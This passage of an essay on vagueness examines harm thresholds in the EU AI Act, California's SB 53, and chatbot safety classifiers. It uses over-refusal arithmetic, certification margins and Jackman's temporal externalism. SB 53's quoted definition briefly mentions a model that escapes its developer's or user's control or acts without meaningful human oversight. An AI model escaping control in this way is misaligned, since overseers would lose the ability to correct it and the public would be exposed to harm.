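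National authorities make the initial decisions, and the Commission can step in when a case crosses borders. This is the kind of delegation Soames describes. So far the authorities have had little effect on where the line falls. They have been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the guidelines came out, found no announced enforcement actions.

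EU lawmakers have since dealt with a vague standard of harm in another way, by leaving it out. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a new ban under Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) does not mention significant harm. Lawmakers banned the practice as a whole, so no authority has to weigh how badly a particular victim suffered. An authority may still have to decide whether an image is "realistic", which is also vague but much easier to judge by looking.

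### Numbers in California's law on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets its harm threshold in numbers, while the EU's Article 5 uses a phrase. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

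An earlier California State Assembly bill analysis gives the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 100 victims, and a later one gives it as more than 50. The change makes more sense as a decision that developers should have to plan for smaller disasters than as a discovery about where catastrophes begin. If the legislators had been trying to find the boundary of the ordinary word "catastrophic", at least one of these figures would have been wrong about an incident with 75 victims. An epistemicist can add that the ordinary word still has its own hidden cutoff, and that an accident that kills 45 people may well be a catastrophe even though the legal definition excludes it.

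The numbers also do not remove all vagueness. If an incident kills 50 people and breaks another person's wrist, it exceeds the 50-person threshold only if a broken wrist is a "serious" injury. "Foreseeable", "material", "expert-level" and "meaningful" can have borderline cases too.

Other numbers determine whom the law covers. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such a model that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions so that they still cover models at the frontier and developers with ample resources. The 10²⁶ figure is therefore a proxy boundary for the vague phrase "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the legislators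 expected it to go out of date. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train models could reach the frontier with fewer operations.

The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a definition applies, whether developers can tell in advance that it will apply to them, and whether it is simple to use. These are good reasons to prefer a number, and they would be just as good if "at the frontier" had no exact boundary. The yearly review does not cover the figure of 50 people, which stays until the legislature changes it.

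SB 53 also makes large developers set their own thresholds. Each must publish a framework describing how it defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but one that chooses a lax threshold and sticks to it has not broken its framework.

### How safety classifiers get their thresholds

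A company that filters its chatbot's replies has to make the same kind of decision when it sets its classifier's threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal.

Suppose that the scores are well calibrated, meaning that people judge about 60% of the items with a score of 0.6 to be harmful, and so on. Let *M* be the cost of sending a harmful item and *R* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Sending an item with score *p* has an expected cost of *pM*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Blocking is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the case when

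*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

If missing a harmful item is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold should be 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, it should be 0.5. The sales company's threshold of 0.7 is right only if blocking a harmless message is about 2.3 times as bad as sending a harmful one. Its customers probably disagree with that weighting, though the company might accept it.

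The formula resembles the expected-value calculation for *N*, but a classifier's score expresses how likely people are to *call* an item harmful, while the company's weights for *N* were meant to express how likely each cutoff was to be the true one. For an epistemicist, even a perfectly calibrated score can differ from the probability that the item is harmful.

A company also needs to know how often its classifier refuses requests it should allow. If almost nobody asks for forbidden content, the company can just count refusals, because nearly all of them will be errors.

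Counting refusals would not measure over-refusal in a category such as harassment, where many requests are borderline. Someone has to label the requests that the classifier should have allowed. If epistemicism is true, some of those labels are wrong and nobody can tell which, so the true over-refusal rate could be 1% or 4% when the reported rate is 2%.

Someone other than the classifier's builder can set the threshold. The formula implies that if some kinds of harm are worse than others, whoever sets the threshold needs a different one for each kind of content. People who only receive the agent's messages have no say in the choice.

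### Margins around the classifier's line

Classifiers are least reliable near the threshold, so engineers commonly have them abstain when a score is close to it and pass the case to a person. Engineers also commonly certify a label by proving that no small change to the input would alter it. One method classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. The larger that label's majority, the larger the change the certificate covers.

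A certificate from either method shows only that the classifier would give the same label in all sufficiently similar cases. This can be mistaken for a margin for error because the margin-for-error principle is also about similar cases, but the principle requires a belief to be *true* in those cases.

Suppose the classifier's score for *n* messages is *n*/50 and the gate blocks scores above 0.7, so it allows 35 messages and blocks the 36th. The company also has the classifier abstain on scores from 0.66 to 0.74, or 33 to 37 messages. The true cutoff is still 31. The third column of the table gives how many messages we could add or remove without changing the label the classifier would give if it never abstained.

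| Messages | Score | Change that leaves the label the same | With abstention | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.56 | 7 | Send | Harmless |
| 30 | 0.60 | 5 | Send | Harmless |
| 31 | 0.62 | 4 | Send | Harmful |
| 32 | 0.64 | 3 | Send | Harmful |
| 35 | 0.70 | 0 | Ask a person | Harmful |
| 38 | 0.76 | 2 | Block | Harmful |

At 31 messages, the company can prove that the label would be the same for every count from 27 to 35. The proof is correct, but harm begins in the middle of that range, so the company has proved that its classifier gives harmless and harmful counts the same label. Abstaining does not catch the mistake, because the classifier requests help only for counts from 33 to 37 and sends 31 or 32 messages without requesting help.

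A perfectly accurate classifier would do worse on this test. It would label a set of 30 messages harmless and a set of 31 harmful, so nobody could certify its label at 30 against the addition of even one message. A classifier that passed the test at every count would have to give every count the same label. A certificate is useful where we already know that a small change does not affect harm, such as when someone corrects a spelling mistake in a message. Near *c*, a small change can affect whether the messages are harmful, and the label should change when it does.

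For text, the size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes the harm. Deleting "not" from "do not stop taking your tablets" is a small edit that could kill someone. Translating the sentence into French changes nearly every word but leaves the danger the same.

The company could widen the band in which the classifier abstains. To include 31 messages, the band would have to reach down to a score of 0.62, but nobody can know that this is low enough. In practice, the width depends on how often the classifier's output differs from its labels and how many cases the staff have time to read. The staff cannot know where *c* is either, but they can notice things the score leaves out, such as that the customer has asked the company to stop.

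### Whether classifiers could change what "harmful" means

In these examples, the classifier's line is wrong because it allows counts above 30. The same line could become correct if the meaning of "harmful" changed. Epistemicists such as Williamson hold that usage fixes the cutoff, and classifiers affect usage. People who never see a platform remove a certain kind of post may stop thinking of such posts as harmful. Those people include annotators, whose labels train the next classifier. If companies let 35 messages through for twenty years, speakers might come to call 35 messages harmless, and the cutoff might rise to 36.

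This would normally affect only what people mean later. If the company certifies today that 35 messages are harmless, its claim is false, because it uses the word's current meaning. Temporal externalism, the view that a word's future use helps fix what it means now, complicates this. Jackman (2004) defends the view in *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*.

Jackman's main example is "gold". In 1650, no available test could distinguish gold from platinum. Chemists later learned to separate them while platinum was still rare, and they classed it as a different metal. Had miners found the large South African deposits of platinum first, we might now recognise two kinds of gold, just as we recognise two kinds of jade. If John Locke called a platinum ring "gold" in 1650, we say he was wrong, but people in that other history would say he was right. Jackman accepts both verdicts,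 although everything up to 1650 was the same in the two histories. Later usage helped to determine what Locke was claiming about the ring.

Applied to vague words, this lets epistemicists answer the complaint that nothing in our usage could select an exact cutoff. Later usage could select one even if present usage does not. The same idea explains why nobody knows the cutoff. Jackman, in *Temporal Externalism, Constitutive Norms, and Theories of Vagueness*, calls a sentence settled true if it is true in every history that could follow from now. If "harmful" could come to have any cutoff from 26 to 36, it is settled that 25 messages are harmless, but not yet settled whether 30 are. On Jackman's view, even the being Williamson imagines, with powers far greater than ours, could not work out the cutoff without seeing the future.

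The company would then have a new reason to choose 25 over 30, because a limit of 25 is harmless however the word's meaning develops. This margin depends only on how much people still have to decide, not on how easily the word could have had a different meaning in the past.

The view also explains judges' rulings differently from Silk's model. Jackman imagines the US Supreme Court coining a word, "brownrate", to mean "with all deliberate speed", and intentionally leaving the details to later courts. He thinks people who introduce such a word intend later decisions to apply to its earlier uses too. A ruling that 30 messages are harmful could then settle what the old law had meant all along. A lawyer who said the day before the ruling that 30 messages were harmless would have been wrong, whereas on Silk's model he was right in the language of the day.

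One objection is that people may never draw the line. We have no plans to give "bald" an exact boundary, for example. Jackman replies that speakers are committed to making their words precise eventually, even if they keep putting it off. But a commitment to draw a line does not determine where the line is, and he concedes that an outside observer might find no exact meaning in a language that had died out. The problem is less serious for "harmful", because regulators and companies keep drawing lines for it, but they draw them in different places and may never settle on one.

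Whether a classifier's line could count as such a decision depends on why people adopt it. *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (Jackman 2005) holds that a later change in usage helps fix what people meant before only if they made the change for good reasons. People stopped calling whales fish because they learned that whales have more in common with mammals, so we say that earlier speakers were wrong about whales. "Zipper" was once a brand name and became the word for any such fastener because the brand was so successful. Nobody learned anything about fasteners, so earlier speakers had made no mistake, and the change does not help fix what they meant.

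If speakers come to call 35 messages harmless because companies have been sending that many for years and everyone has got used to it, the word has changed in the way that "zipper" did. The company chose its threshold by weighing lost sales against complaints, which gives no one a reason to believe that 35 messages are harmless. Its certificate from today would still be false. (If customers got so used to the messages that they slept through them, the messages might really do less damage, but that would be a change in the customers and not in the word.)

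A classifier could still contribute to a change of the other kind. Suppose it shows that people call 31 phone calls a day harmful and 31 messages harmless, although a customer loses the same amount of sleep either way. If people then start calling both harmful, they have a reason for the change, and on Jackman's view the revised use would help determine what they mean by the word today. They could also have removed the inconsistency by calling both harmless. Jackman does not think this matters, because a change can be an improvement even if a different change would have been one too. That is easier to accept for the name of a metal than for a safety standard, where only one of the two consistent uses protects the customer.

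Even then, the classifier's line would not automatically be right. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, stresses that future speakers can be mistaken, just as present ones can. He suggests that a word means whatever makes the most of our commitments true over time, so even a universal habit can be wrong. If everyone followed the classifier on 33 messages but also kept saying that nothing harmless leaves a person exhausted, they might have to give up the habit of following the classifier on that case.

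It is also unclear whether temporal externalism applies to "harmful" at all. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) argues that the theory can be true of some natural kind terms, such as words for substances and species, where later science can show what earlier speakers were talking about. Jackman himself allows that a temporal externalist may treat "bald" as indeterminate. If "harmful" in a safety policy works like "wrong", as the Moral Twin Earth argument suggests, its boundary might not follow usage in either direction.

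These doubts matter to the customer because, if any change in usage could alter what today's claims mean, a company with enough influence could make its own certificate true by getting people used to more messages. Jackman's restriction to changes made for good reasons prevents this, but someone still has to judge whether a change in how people talk about harm came from discovery or from habit. The companies whose classifiers caused the change will have an interest in the answer.
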